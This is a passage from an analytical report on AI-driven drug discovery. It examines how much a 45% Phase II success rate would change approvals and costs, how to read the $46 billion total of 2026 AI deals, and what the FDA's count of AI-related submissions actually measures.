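The last term is the share of applications that regulators approve. The BIO study's rates for 2011–2020, the source of the 29%, are 52.0% for Phase I, 28.9% for Phase II, 57.8% for Phase III and 90.6% for approval, which multiply to 7.9%. Raising only the Phase II rate to 45% gives 12.3%, so the same number of drugs entering trials would produce 56% more approvals.

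Companies would also need fewer Phase II programs for each approval. At BIO's success rates of 28.9% in Phase II, 57.8% in Phase III and 90.6% at FDA review, about 15% of Phase II programs reach approval, so companies need an average of 6.6 programs per approval. If the Phase II rate rose to 45% and the other rates stayed the same, they would need 4.2.

BIO's data are old, but newer data show a similar Phase II success rate. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling* (Chancellor, 2024) used the same database, Biomedtracker, to calculate rates for 10,954 programs between 2014 and 2023. The Phase II rate was 28.0%, compared with the 29% baseline. The overall likelihood of approval had fallen to 6.7%, mainly because fewer drugs passed Phase I and Phase III.

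| Rates used | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III | Review | Likelihood of approval | Phase II programs per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIO, 2011–2020 | 52.0% | 28.9% | 57.8% | 90.6% | 7.9% | 6.6 |
| BIO, with Phase II at 45% | 52.0% | 45.0% | 57.8% | 90.6% | 12.3% | 4.2 |
| Chancellor, 2014–2023 | 47.3% | 28.0% | 55.0% | 91.8% | 6.7% | 7.1 |
| Chancellor, with Phase II at 45% | 47.3% | 45.0% | 55.0% | 91.8% | 10.7% | 4.4 |

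For now, a higher success rate would have little effect on the supply of new medicines, because AI-native biotechs run a small share of the industry's programs. If they ran 5% of all Phase II programs, a 45% success rate in those programs would raise total approvals by less than 3%.

### PitchBook's projection of 18%

PitchBook's analysts expect a larger improvement. If the early results persist, they wrote in the report that BioSpace covered, the probability of success "may increase from approximately 8% to 18%". We can get almost exactly this result by putting a Phase I rate of 85% (the middle of their 80% to 90% range) and a Phase II rate of 40% into the formula, and leaving BIO's later rates alone:

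$$0.85 \times 0.40 \times 0.578 \times 0.906 \approx 0.178$$

More of the increase comes from Phase I than from Phase II. With only the higher Phase I rate, the likelihood of approval would be 12.9%, and with only the higher Phase II rate it would be 10.9%.

That is a problem for the projection, because a high Phase I success rate may be weak evidence that a company's drugs are good. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the chemist Andreas Bender and colleagues, who point out that most AI-derived programs involve established biology and chemistry, where safety and dosing problems are less likely. Chancellor reports that the industry's Phase I success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% in 2021–2023, partly because companies increasingly enroll patients in Phase I, look for early signs that the drug works, and drop unpromising drugs before paying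 for a larger trial. Some of the gap between AI-native biotechs and the industry could therefore reflect differences in how strictly companies screen drugs in Phase I.

The projection uses a Phase II rate based on ten drugs. That rate's 95% range is 12% to 74%, which would put the likelihood of approval anywhere from 5% to 33%, even if every other rate were exactly right.

The later rates are also a problem because they are averages across all diseases. About half of the studies of AI-discovered drugs were in cancer, according to *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine*. In Chancellor's data, cancer drugs have a 4.7% chance of approval, against 6.4% for kidney drugs and 19.1% for blood disorders. A cancer-heavy group of drugs should probably do worse than BIO's average after Phase II. For the same reason, a 40% Phase II success rate would be more impressive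 for such a group than it looks.

### When more drugs pass but no more of them work

Both the 12.3% and the 18% depend on the Phase III success rate staying the same. That assumption is reasonable if AI makes drugs better, but not if companies let weaker drugs through Phase II.

If 1,000 drugs enter Phase II, then at BIO's rates 289 pass, 167 of those pass Phase III, and regulators approve 151. If 450 passed Phase II instead, the number of approvals would depend on how the 161 extra drugs fared in Phase III and regulatory review.

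| Phase II rate and quality of the extra drugs | Enter Phase III | Phase III success rate | Approved | Likelihood of approval from Phase I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.9%, no extra drugs | 289 | 58% | 151 | 7.9% |
| 45%, extra drugs as good as the rest | 450 | 58% | 236 | 12.3% |
| 45%, extra drugs half as likely to pass Phase III | 450 | 47% | 193 | 10.1% |
| 45%, none of the extra drugs work | 450 | 37% | 151 | 7.9% |

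In the last row, companies have a much higher Phase II success rate but the same number of approved drugs as before, and they have run 161 more Phase III trials. If AI-native biotechs had a Phase II success rate of 45% but a Phase III rate of only 37%, they would be no better than the industry at turning Phase II programs into medicines.

Letting more drugs through can be the right choice, because a strict company also discards some drugs that would have worked. The 12.3% figure could also be too low if AI led companies to better targets, because more of their drugs should then pass Phase III too. Hardly any AI-discovered drugs have finished Phase III, so nobody can yet say which row is closest.

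### What fewer failures would save

Shaywitz and colleagues found that improving clinical success helps most, especially around Phase II. This agrees with an earlier analysis, *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, in which Bender and Cortés-Ciriano (2021) concluded that choosing the right compounds to take forward matters more than speed or cost. They complained that most AI research was about how to make a given compound, and much less was about which compound to make.

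A simplified calculation shows why Phase II matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a program costs $15 million in Phase I, $40 million in Phase II and $150 million in Phase III. At BIO's success rates, each approval requires 12.7 programs in Phase I, 6.6 in Phase II and 1.9 in Phase III, so the trials cost about $741 million per approved drug. Of that, $205 million pays for the approved drug's own trials and $536 million pays for programs that failed.

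| A 20% improvement in | Saving per approval from a lower failure rate | Saving per approval from a lower cost |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | $30 million | $38 million |
| Phase II | $150 million | $53 million |
| Phase III | $94 million | $57 million |

Cutting the Phase II failure rate by 20% saves the most and raises the success rate from 29% to 43%. A success rate of 45% would be a slightly larger improvement and, in this example, would save $163 million per approval, or 22%. But if none of the extra drugs entering Phase III worked, the added trials would raise the cost per approval by about $160 million.

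Phase II ranks first partly because of how the comparison is set up. It has the highest failure rate, so cutting that rate by a fifth prevents the most failures. If we instead raise each stage's success rate by a fifth, the improvement in Phase III saves more, at $123 million against $76 million for Phase II. Neither comparison accounts for how hard each improvement would be to achieve.

In an essay for the OECD also called *AI in Drug Discovery*, K.Z. Szalay of the biotech Turbine uses the 2021 analysis to estimate that AI could save slightly over $1 billion per new drug. Szalay writes that cutting the failure rate by 20% at every step would halve the cost of a project. In the example above, the same cut in the trials and the regulatory review saves about a third, so a half is plausible once laboratory work is included. Szalay expects the main benefit to be that companies could afford to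 develop drugs for rarer diseases.

### Too many candidates

Cheaper discovery could also make the industry less productive. The venture capitalist Bruce Booth, who believes in AI for biology, argued this on the LifeSciVC blog in October 2026. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) summarizes his argument and adds a biological one.

Booth argues that AI lets a small team design molecules that once required a large research department, but that the models work best on familiar proteins and chemistry. Companies therefore produce many more drugs against targets that are already popular. Booth counts more than 100 programs worldwide against each of the top eight targets. These programs compete for toxicity-testing laboratories, manufacturing capacity and patients, and many of the resulting drugs will be no better than existing treatments. Booth expects the industry's productivity to worsen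 for three to five years as a result, then improve.

Other counts support the claim about crowding. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets* (2026) found that 37 targets, about 2% of those in active research, account for roughly a quarter of all drugs in development. Patients are also already hard to find. IQVIA reports that trials took longer in 2025 and that slow enrollment was an important reason. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* notes that the industry's pipeline has doubled while the FDA still approves around 50 novel drugs a year. Formation Bio has a commercial interest in arguing that trials are the main bottleneck, but the approval numbers are public.

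Booth compares the situation to the sequencing of the human genome. In 2001, Lehman Brothers and McKinsey predicted that sequencing would flood companies with unproven targets and raise failure rates and costs, and productivity did decline. The parallel is imperfect because those targets were new, while Booth is worried about old ones. Drugs against old targets should fail less often in Phase II, but more of them will fail commercially.

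A rising Phase II success rate could result from companies crowding around proven targets. Suppose ten companies test drugs against one proven target and six succeed, while ten others each test a new target and two succeed. The first group has the higher success rate, 60% against 20%, but doctors may need only two or three of its drugs, while the second group has found two new ways to treat disease. Chancellor similarly argues that an industry that wanted every program to succeed would only develop "me-too drugs".

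Booth accepts that patients can still benefit from a crowded field. Zasocitinib, for example, came after another drug against the same enzyme and cleared the skin of more patients. But he objects that returns across the industry suffer even when the best drug wins.

Pearlman thinks the bottleneck would remain even if companies spread out across new targets. Someone would still have to find out whether acting on a target helps patients, and AI has little human data to predict that from. More well-made molecules would just lengthen the wait for trials. Suppose hospitals can handle 400 Phase II programs a year. At BIO's rates, about 61 will lead to approved drugs, even if the number of candidates waiting to enter doubles. Raising the Phase II success rate to 45% would increase the number of approved drugs to 94. Real capacity can grow, but patients and trial sites are much harder to add than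 molecules.

A true rate of 45% on new targets would therefore be strong evidence against Pearlman's view that AI has not moved the bottleneck, but the same rate on crowded targets would fit Booth's argument rather well.

### More chances and earlier failures

PitchBook's analysts see the abundance as an advantage, arguing that AI-native biotechs can take "more shots on goal without escalating costs". They expect venture returns to exceed the 19.5% a year earned on investments made in 2012–2014. In Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an early-stage biotech investor agrees that clinical development is the main reason drugs keep getting more expensive to develop, but still expects AI to produce more and better medicines.

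Extra candidates are most useful if companies can pick the best ones before Phase II. Suppose 29 of every 100 candidates would pass, and a model rejects half of the 71 that would fail and a tenth of the 29 that would pass. About 62 candidates remain, and 42% of them pass. To fill 100 places in Phase II, the company needs about 162 candidates, which is affordable if AI has made them cheap. Better selection alone then raises the number of successes from 29 to 42.

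The difficulty is building a model that can predict whether a drug helps patients. In *How AI Is and Isn't Rewriting the Life of a Drug*, a podcast from the investment bank William Blair, an analyst says that reducing clinical failures, especially in Phase II, is probably the biggest long-term opportunity. But the analyst considers the tools for this less developed than those for finding and ranking candidates. Until those tools improve, Booth's forecast for the next few years seems more likely than PitchBook's.

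Companies can also drop drugs earlier without any such model, by looking for signs of benefit in Phase I. For the kidney pill, they might enroll a few patients and measure a marker of scarring in their urine. Suppose this lowers the Phase I success rate from 52% to 33% and raises the Phase II rate to 45%. The likelihood of approval stays at 7.9%, but fewer bad drugs reach Phase II, and the cost per approval in the earlier example falls by about $95 million, as long as Phase I costs no more than before. Chancellor argues that companies should celebrate an early, well-judged decision to stop a drug much as they do an approval.

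AI-native biotechs don't seem to be rejecting weak drugs in Phase I, where 80% to 90% of their drugs pass. They may be rejecting them earlier, on a computer or in the laboratory. If so, their Phase II success rate should eventually rise well above that of similar companies, but IQVIA has not yet seen this difference.

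## How the $46 billion in investment and licensing deals adds up

Investors and drug companies made $46 billion in AI drug-discovery deals in the first half of 2026 without waiting for better Phase II evidence. Drug companies will owe most of that money only if particular drugs succeed. Judging by other counts from the same months, investors and partners committed roughly $7 billion without such conditions.

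It is unclear who compiled the $46 billion total and which deals they included. The total depends heavily on which value is used for each deal. *AstraZeneca strikes $40 million AI drug discovery deal with insitro* (Wingrove, 2026) values an October deal between AstraZeneca and the AI-native biotech insitro at $40 million, while pharmaphorum's *AI in drug discovery and development* (2026) puts it at $1.5 billion, almost 40 times as much. The $40 million is presumably what AstraZeneca expects to pay early on, with the rest depending on results.

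### Too large for venture capital

J.P. Morgan's *Q2 2026 Biopharma Licensing and Venture Report* (2026) puts venture funding for all biopharma companies, with or without AI, at $16.3 billion for the half-year, using figures from DealForma, a database of drug-industry deals. The report seems to omit the largest AI round, the $2.1 billion raised by Isomorphic Labs in London, since it lists only $1.1 billion for all British companies. Adding that round gives $18.4 billion. Even if all of that had gone to AI companies, about $27.6 billion of the $46 billion would have had to come from sources other than venture funding.

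AI companies attracted 11.5% of venture financing rounds for new drugs worldwide and 19.2% of the money, according to *AI制药进入临床兑现关键期 国内龙头获近百亿美元合作* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The article gives the total for all companies as 26.75 billion yuan, but AI companies would then have raised only about $700 million, a third of Isomorphic's round. The unit is presumably dollars, which makes the AI share about $5.1 billion.

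Stock market listings add little. J.P. Morgan counted 13 biopharma listings that raised $5 billion in total. Generate:Biomedicines, whose asthma antibody is in Phase III, raised $400 million in its listing.

Acquisitions could in principle fill the gap. J.P. Morgan counted $96 billion in upfront payments for whole companies, and IQVIA's *Biopharma M&A mid-year 2026 update* (2026) reports a total of $130 billion. Counting one large purchase as an AI deal would raise the AI total substantially. But "investment and licensing deals" is an odd description for a total made up mostly of acquisitions, and the best-known purchase of an AI-native biotech in those months cost only about $400 million.

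That leaves licensing. PharmaCube, a Chinese drug-industry database, counted $1.8 billion in upfront payments for AI deals in the half-year, and more than $50 billion once milestones are included, according to 钛媒体's *AI制药2026*, a November article from the Chinese technology press. Both figures were well above those for all of 2025. They allow a rough reconstruction:

| Component, first half of 2026 | Without conditions | With every milestone |
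|---|---|---|
| Venture rounds | $5.1 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Generate:Biomedicines share offering | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Licensing deals | $1.8 billion | over $50 billion |
| Total | $7.3 billion | over $55 billion |

The $46 billion is more than six times the first total and somewhat below the second, so whoever compiled it almost certainly counted licensing deals at headline value but defined an AI deal more narrowly than PharmaCube does. If about $5.5 billion of the $46 billion is investment, the other $40 billion or so is licensing, and only about $1.5 billion of that was due on signing.

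### What counts as an AI deal

Analysts have no shared rule for this, and some large commitments fit no category well. For example, Lilly and the chip company Nvidia plan to spend up to $1 billion over five years, partly on a joint laboratory near San Francisco. This is neither a licence nor an investment in a biotech. New Market Pitch's *What is the latest update in the AI in drug discovery market?*, from a firm that sells market research, puts Lilly's AI deals in the first quarter at over $3.75 billion. Lilly's deal with Insilico and the Nvidia plan add up to exactly $3.75 billion, so some analysts probably count such spending.

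By contrast, IQVIA's count of licensing deals excludes AI-focused partnerships, so it doesn't give the AI share.

Deal totals exclude arrangements that involve no payment. Lilly's TuneLab, for example, gives selected biotechs free use of models that Lilly trained on data costing more than $1 billion to produce. In return, the biotechs let the models train on their experimental results without handing over the raw data. More than 135 companies had joined by September, according to TMTPost (钛媒体). Deal totals also exclude drug companies' spending on their own AI teams, which could well be larger than what they pay to biotechs.

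J.P. Morgan counted $166.7 billion in headline value for all drug licensing deals in the half-year. Lanier's *Biopharma shatters quarterly deal record with $90.4B Q2 haul* gives a similar total of $170 billion for biopharma deals, 22% more than a year earlier. PharmaCube's $50 billion would be about 30% of J.P. Morgan's total. But AI deals accounted for only about 18% of the upfront cash, which J.P. Morgan puts at 6% of headline value, or about $10 billion. The comparison is rough, since the two databases may classify deals differently, but AI deals seem to depend more on future success than other drug deals do.

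### Lilly's deal with Insilico

In March 2026, Eli Lilly agreed to pay Insilico Medicine as much as $2.75 billion. *Big Pharma Bets Big on AI* reports that Lilly gets exclusive rights to develop and sell undisclosed drugs that had not yet been tested in humans. The deal could take Lilly into new treatments for metabolic disease, according to BioWorld.

Lilly owed $115 million upfront, or 4.2% of the $2.75 billion maximum. BioWorld's wording suggests that the $2.75 billion excludes the upfront payment, but other accounts include it, as is usual for such figures. If it is included, milestone payments make up the remaining $2.64 billion or so. These cover trial progress, regulatory approval (often with separate sums for the United States, Europe and Japan) and annual sales.

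Lilly would also pay royalties, a percentage of sales. Headline values normally leave these out because nobody can predict their size. For a very successful drug, royalties could be worth more than all the milestone payments. A 10% royalty on $5 billion in yearly sales would bring in $500 million a year.

Lilly's upfront payment was high for preclinical drugs, but it covered several of them, so the price per drug may have been typical. J.P. Morgan put the median upfront payment for preclinical drugs licensed by large drug companies at $40 million in cash and shares in the first half of 2026, down from $75 million in 2025.

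The 4.2% upfront share falls between the industry's 6% and the 3.6% for AI deals in PharmaCube's count. Across the industry, upfront cash fell from 13% of headline value in 2019 to 7% in 2023–2025, according to J.P. Morgan's data. The share was much lower in an August 2025 AI deal reported by BioWorld, in which the Chinese company XtalPi received $51 million upfront from DoveTree out of a potential $5.99 billion, or less than 1%.

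### What the milestones are worth

To estimate what a licensing deal is worth at signing, analysts multiply each milestone by the chance of reaching it and add the upfront payment:

$$\text{Expected value} = U + \sum_i p_i M_i$$

Here *U* is the upfront payment, *M* is the size of a milestone payment and *p* is the chance that the drug reaches that milestone. Lilly and Insilico announced only the milestone total, so the split below is invented, but the upfront payment and the total match their deal. The chances are based on the BIO study's success rates and two assumptions: 70% of preclinical drugs reach human trials, and a third of approved drugs sell well enough to trigger the sales milestones.

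| Payment | Amount | Chance of payment | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upfront | $115 million | 100% | $115 million |
| Start of Phase I | $50 million | 70% | $35 million |
| Start of Phase II | $85 million | 36% | $31 million |
| Start of Phase III | $200 million | 11% | $21 million |
| Approval | $500 million | 5.5% | $28 million |
| Sales targets | $1,800 million | 1.8% | $33 million |
| Total | $2,750 million | | $263 million |

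The deal's expected value is less than a tenth of its headline value, and the upfront payment makes up almost half of that expected value. Sales milestones make up about two-thirds of the headline value but an eighth of the expected value.

The milestone payments also come late. If the trials start after 1, 2.5 and 5 years, approval comes after 9 and the sales targets are met after 12, the whole deal would be worth about $207 million to Insilico today, discounted at 10% a year.

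A Phase II success rate of 45% would raise the expected value before discounting from $263 million to $308 million, or from 9.5% to 11% of the headline value. The gain is limited because the first two milestones don't depend on Phase II and the later ones remain unlikely.

The number of drugs doesn't change the expected value, as long as they share the milestones equally and have the same chances of reaching them, but it does affect how likely Lilly is to pay the full amount. If the deal covered four drugs that succeeded or failed independently, Lilly would pay in full only if all four reached their sales targets, a chance of about one in nine million.

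The real chances could be higher or lower than these. Lilly presumably picked drugs it thought were better than average. But a partner can drop a drug that works, because a competitor's drug is better or a new chief executive has other plans, and then it never owes the remaining milestone payments.

In the same example, another $1 billion in sales milestones would raise the headline value by 36% but the expected value by only 7%. The two companies could easily have agreed to this, because Insilico would gain a more impressive announcement and Lilly would pay the extra sum only if it had a highly profitable drug. A rise in total headline value from one year to the next is therefore weak evidence that drug companies are spending more.

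If the $46 billion is about $5.5 billion in investment and $40.5 billion in licensing, and the milestones are worth the same fraction of their face value as in this example, the expected value of the total is roughly $9 billion. No plausible success rates would bring it near $46 billion.

### The largest deals of the half-year

The table below lists some of the largest AI deals from January to June 2026. In four of the five licensing deals, most of the headline value very probably depends on milestones.

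| Deal | Kind | Money without conditions | Conditional money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic Labs | Venture round | $2.1 billion | None |
| Earendil Labs | Venture round | $787 million | None |
| Generate:Biomedicines | Share offering | $400 million | None |
| Lilly and Insilico | Licence | $115 million | About $2.64 billion |
| Sanofi and Earendil | Licence | Some | Most of $2.56 billion |
| SK Biopharmaceuticals and Insilico | Collaboration | Some | Most of over $2.5 billion |
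| Takeda and Iambic | Collaboration | Some | Most of over $1.7 billion |
| Incyte and Genesis Molecular AI | Collaboration | Some | Most of over $1 billion |

The Lilly deal has the highest headline value, ahead of Isomorphic's round, but Isomorphic's round includes about 18 times as much unconditional money.

Investors sometimes release a venture round in stages, or tranches, as the company meets its goals. J.P. Morgan counts all the tranches of a round together, so the $7 billion in venture money may include money that biotechs have yet to receive.

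Insilico appears twice in the table and had also signed other deals. New Market Pitch counted three Insilico deals in the first quarter, worth up to $3.6 billion combined. With the SK deal, the total is more than $6 billion, or about 13% of the $46 billion. By August, Insilico had signed ten deals in 2026 with a combined headline value of nearly $10 billion, according to 中财网.

Venture money was even more concentrated. Isomorphic and Earendil together raised $2.9 billion, over half of the estimated $5.1 billion. New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI in drug discovery market* attributes 81.5% of the first quarter's AI funding to Earendil's round. BioPharma Dive, which tracks a narrower set of 68 biotech rounds worth $9.1 billion, reported that Isomorphic's funding partly inflated the whole sector's half-year total.

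BioCentury found that seven of the 14 biotech rounds of $200 million or more went to companies that describe AI as a core part of their strategy, although such companies made up only about 24% of financings. If Isomorphic and Earendil were among them, the seven rounds raised at least $3.9 billion, about three-quarters of the AI total. The number of biotech venture deals was close to its lowest for a first half in a decade.

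The biggest AI rounds also go against the general pattern. In BioSpace's *5 largest VC rounds of H1 2026*, Mike Nelson of the law firm Cooley says that investors still prefer later-stage companies with less left to prove about their drugs. J.P. Morgan puts the median round at $22 million for discovery-stage companies and $63 million for those in Phase II. Isomorphic raised almost 100 times the discovery-stage median without having shown that any of its drugs works in patients.

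### Why investors pay more for AI companies

A company's valuation is the total value of its shares at the price new investors pay. When the Chinese AI company Anew Labs raised $290 million in September at a valuation of $1.5 billion, its new investors received about 19% of the company. At a higher valuation, founders can raise the same amount by giving up a smaller share of the company.

AI-native biotechs had a median valuation of $78 million in 2024, almost twice the industry's. Their funding rounds had also been larger over the previous five years, at $21.8 million compared with $13.7 million for the industry, according to PitchBook data in Fierce Biotech. PitchBook's analysts attributed the gap to investors' expectations that AI would make research more efficient and trials more successful, and to a "frenzied AI investment environment".

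An analyst at Frost & Sullivan told S&P Global that investors value companies that can find drugs sooner, succeed more often and spend less on each program. Speed matters to venture funds because they have to return money to their backers within a fixed period. BioSpace reported that PitchBook's analysts expect faster results to let funds sell their stakes earlier and invest the money in new companies.

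Paying about twice as much would make sense if AI both raised the Phase II success rate from 29% to 45% and brought drugs to market two years sooner. The higher success rate would make a drug entering trials 56% more likely to reach approval. For investors who want a return of 15% a year, the earlier launch would make the payoff worth another 32%. Multiplying the two gives slightly more than double, so the 2024 premium was reasonable for an investor who accepted both claims in full. An investor who accepted the time savings but assumed an ordinary Phase II rate could justify a premium of about a third, though a higher Phase I rate or lower costs could add to that.

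Some of the premium probably reflected investors' expectation that AI companies would attract later buyers, rather than the value of their drugs. Those investors can profit even if the science disappoints, as long as they sell in time. The medians may also come from different kinds of companies, since an AI-native biotech with well-known founders in San Francisco would have been expensive even without AI.

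By 2026, the typical AI company no longer seems to raise larger rounds than other biotechs, since BioCentury's median was lower for AI companies. BioCentury and PitchBook define AI companies differently, so the change may be smaller than it looks. But a shrinking premium for most AI companies would make sense, because almost every new biotech now uses AI and investors can no longer tell much from the label. The investor Boyang Wang, quoted in 钛媒体, argues that experimental data have become scarcer than models, and that companies able to build up exclusive data will be the ones that can set prices.

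### From July to December

Funding became more concentrated in the second half of the year. On November 17, Isomorphic announced a $5 billion round, more than half of the $9.67 billion that PharmaCube had counted for all AI drug companies in the first three quarters. Isomorphic has now raised $7.7 billion, including $2.1 billion in the first half and $600 million in 2025. According to Dogum, the company reported positive preclinical results and plans to use the money to expand its design software and move its drugs toward clinical trials.

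Other companies raised far less. Dogum lists $311 million for Enveda in September, $237 million for Pathos AI in October, and $110 million for Boltz and $25 million for PsiThera in November. The Anew Labs round, listed in We Will Cure's *AI drug discovery venture funding tracker 2026*, brings the total for these five companies to just under $1 billion, and Isomorphic raised five times that. Investors evidently weren't ranking companies by clinical evidence, since Enveda has early results from human trials and Isomorphic doesn't.

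The general AI companies have also begun to buy biotechs. In April, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bought Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in its own shares. Coefficient was less than a year old. Large drug companies have paid a median of $226 million for discovery-stage companies since 2021, according to J.P. Morgan. Anthropic was mainly buying a team of scientists, whom it moved into its life-sciences group. Paying in shares made the price easier to afford.

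Anthropic disclosed its second purchase, Mithril Medicine, on October 27. The company's founder, Cody Tranbarger, was its only full-time employee. He used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories and at least five research contractors. Mithril had two antibody programs for rare muscular dystrophies, and Tranbarger took one of them from design to mouse data in 18 months. The programs are the first drugs Anthropic has owned. That antibody will be ready for human trials in late 2028 at the earliest.

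OpenAI took a different route and bought Orchestra Bio, whose software manages drug research projects, on October 20 for an undisclosed sum. It plans to combine the software with GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, to build agents that can schedule experiments and track their progress. Both companies' purchases suggest that AI companies now see drug development as a business to enter themselves, and the deals create competitors for the biotechs that sell similar services to drug companies. The purchases are not evidence about success in trials.

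### Informed buyers or cheap options

Some observers treat the deals as evidence that the technology works, because the buyers are in a position to judge it. A drug company's scientists can usually examine a biotech's unpublished data before signing, and they can recognize a good molecule. Some buyers have also signed further deals with the same biotech, which they probably would not have done if the first molecules had been poor. Lilly licensed Insilico's software in 2023 and agreed to a $100 million research collaboration in November 2025, before signing the much larger deal four months later. Sanofi's deal with Earendil was its second major one, BioWorld reports, and Incyte expanded an existing partnership with Genesis.

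*Q1 2026* (Monk, 2026) counts 36 major AI partnerships in the first quarter, up from 18 a year earlier. Monk considers the breadth of these deals more important than their number, because drug companies are also building AI into clinical development, manufacturing and sales. That would be hard to explain if they were only experimenting. But running a factory more efficiently with AI doesn't show that AI can choose a drug target. The increase may also partly reflect a strong market, since an index of biotech shares rose about 30% in the half-year and companies sign more deals of all kinds when money is plentiful.

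The opposing view is that drug companies are buying cheap options. An option is the right, for a small payment now, to buy something later at an agreed price. Lilly paid $115 million for the right to develop Insilico's drugs, and it can stop whenever the results disappoint. J.P. Morgan notes that, across the industry, milestone payments give buyers access to a drug while limiting their losses. A company can reasonably buy an option on something it expects to fail if the potential profit is large enough. It may also buy one mainly because its competitors have.

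GEN's *Pharma races to scale AI as billions flow into drug discovery* describes the recent investment as "decoupled from clinical proof". Ilancheran's *The 2026 Pharma R&D AI Sourcing Map* found that discovery still dominates the year's deals and that clinical development is only the next step. The deal terms are consistent with this. 钛媒体 reports that drug companies rarely commit to one AI supplier because they worry about tying themselves to models that will soon be out of date. They usually limit exclusivity to a single target or project.

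The option view explains the $46 billion better, because most of it is the agreed price of things that drug companies may never buy. The informed-buyer view is more convincing for the upfront payments, because $1.8 billion in half a year is a lot of money and repeat customers are good evidence that AI-native biotechs deliver molecules that experienced chemists want. But nobody had yet given drugs like those in the Lilly deal to a patient, so the buyers had no private knowledge of how they would do in Phase II, and even Lilly, with its better advisers, was guessing.

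Milestone payments will be more informative than new announcements. XtalPi, for example, had received a second payment of $19 million from a platform partnership by August. The most informative payment will be the one at the start of Phase III, because the partner making it has seen the Phase II results and is about to spend far more on the next trial. Only about one preclinical drug in ten reaches that point in the example above.

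## What the FDA's count of AI-related submissions measures

Drug companies sign AI deals mainly to get new molecules, but when they mention AI to the FDA, they have usually used it for something else, such as choosing patients for a trial, reading biopsies or checking a factory's output. The FDA's count of more than 1,500 AI-related submissions therefore shows roughly how widely companies use AI to develop drugs, but it is a poor measure of how many drugs AI has discovered.

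### Who counted, and over what years

A limited search did not find the FDA's own statement of the 1,500 figure, so it is unclear which part of the agency made the count, which years it covered and what qualified as AI-related. Earlier counts from two of the FDA's centers give some idea. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) reviews most drugs, and the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) reviews products such as vaccines and gene therapies.

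CDER received one AI-related submission in 2016 and three in 2018. The number rose to 132 in 2021 and 170 in 2022, according to Eglovitch's *FDA sees rapid uptick in drug and biologic submissions with AI/ML components* (2023). The FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* gives a total of over 500 for 2016 to 2023. In October 2025, the FDA's Gabriel Innes said CDER had received more than 1,000 since 2016, according to Eglovitch's *FDA officials* (2025). Innes also said that 248 INDs, the requests to begin human trials, included AI in 2024.

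Later counts are confusing. RAPS's *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity* reports that in December 2025 Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official, put CDER's total at over 800. In June 2026, the FDA's Anindita Saha told a conference that CDER and CBER together had received over 1,000, as Eglovitch reported in *DIA* (2026). These are all round minimums, and some speakers were probably repeating old figures. The FDA's published totals also lag. FDA slides that IntuitionLabs dates to May 2024 give over 300, which is about what CDER had received by the end of 2022.

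CDER's yearly number grew by at least 20% a year between 2022 and 2024. If that growth continued after Innes spoke, CDER alone would have reached about 1,400 by the end of November 2026. Slightly faster growth, or some submissions to CBER, would bring the total past 1,500. The figure is therefore most likely a running total since 2016 for drugs and biological products, and is about three times the count for 2016 to 2023.

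IntuitionLabs also reports more than 560 submissions to CBER by January 2025. That count is doubtful, because when the FDA announced its draft guidance on AI that month, it referred to more than 500 submissions for drugs and biological products together. Adding the CBER count to Innes's 1,000 gives almost 1,600, but that explanation is only as reliable as the CBER count.

Someone may also have confused drug submissions with the FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices, such as software that flags possible tumors on a scan. That list had 1,357 entries on December 5, 2025 (Lunde, 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*) and over 1,600 by September 2026 (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*), so it also passed 1,500 in 2026. The word "submissions" fits drugs better, because the device list counts products that companies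 may already sell, while a drug submission may only be a request to start a trial.

### One drug, several submissions

FDA staff counted AI-related submissions from 2016 to 2021 by searching for terms such as "machine learning", Eglovitch reported in 2023. If they still do this, a submission that mentions AI in passing counts as much as one whose main result depends on it, and a submission may not be counted if the company calls its AI model "statistical".

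Some uses of AI never reach the FDA as a submission. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance for drug companies, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, notes that companies generally keep their own records of how they monitor side effects after approval and show them to the FDA on request, for example during an inspection.

One drug can also account for several submissions. Suppose the company developing the kidney pill uses AI to predict toxicity and includes the results in its IND. Two years later, it sends the FDA a plan for a Phase II trial in which a second model selects the patients. After Phase III, it applies for approval and includes biopsy scores from a third model. That could add three to the count, and all three would remain even if the FDA rejected the drug.

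None of this requires AI to have helped discover the pill. CDER counted more than 500 submissions from 2016 to 2023, and the 75 drugs in Jayatunga's study would need to have produced about seven each to account for them all. Some AI-discovered drugs belong to companies outside the study, but most of the submissions were probably for drugs that chemists had found without much help from AI.

A submission also doesn't mean an approval. The FDA has yet to approve an AI-discovered drug, though zasocitinib is under review. Outsiders can't check how the submissions fared, because much of what companies send the FDA is confidential. When someone at the June conference asked whether the agency would publish information about the submissions, Saha said it was still working out how to share what it could.

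### What AI does in a submission

Most of the submissions concern cancer drugs, followed by drugs for digestive, neurological and psychiatric conditions. The submissions can involve quite different uses of AI.

In November 2022, the FDA authorized Kineret, an arthritis drug, for emergency use in some hospital patients with COVID-19. The drug seemed to help people with a high level of a certain blood protein, but no test for that protein was on sale in the United States. FDA staff used machine learning to develop SCORE2, a substitute that doctors could use to select patients from information they already had, such as age and routine blood results (IntuitionLabs discusses it as a case study). AI had no part in discovering Kineret, which had been on the market since 2001.

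**Predicting dose response.** A model for the kidney pill might use patients' weight, age and kidney function to predict how much of the drug stays in their blood and how much that slows the disease. The company could use the predictions to choose one or two doses for Phase III instead of testing four. The FDA's own staff use a machine learning tool, pyDarwin, to help choose between models of how a drug moves through the body.

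A trial's endpoint sometimes depends on what a specialist sees in a scan or tissue sample, and AI can help read these images. The best-documented example is AIM-NASH, a tool for scoring liver biopsies.

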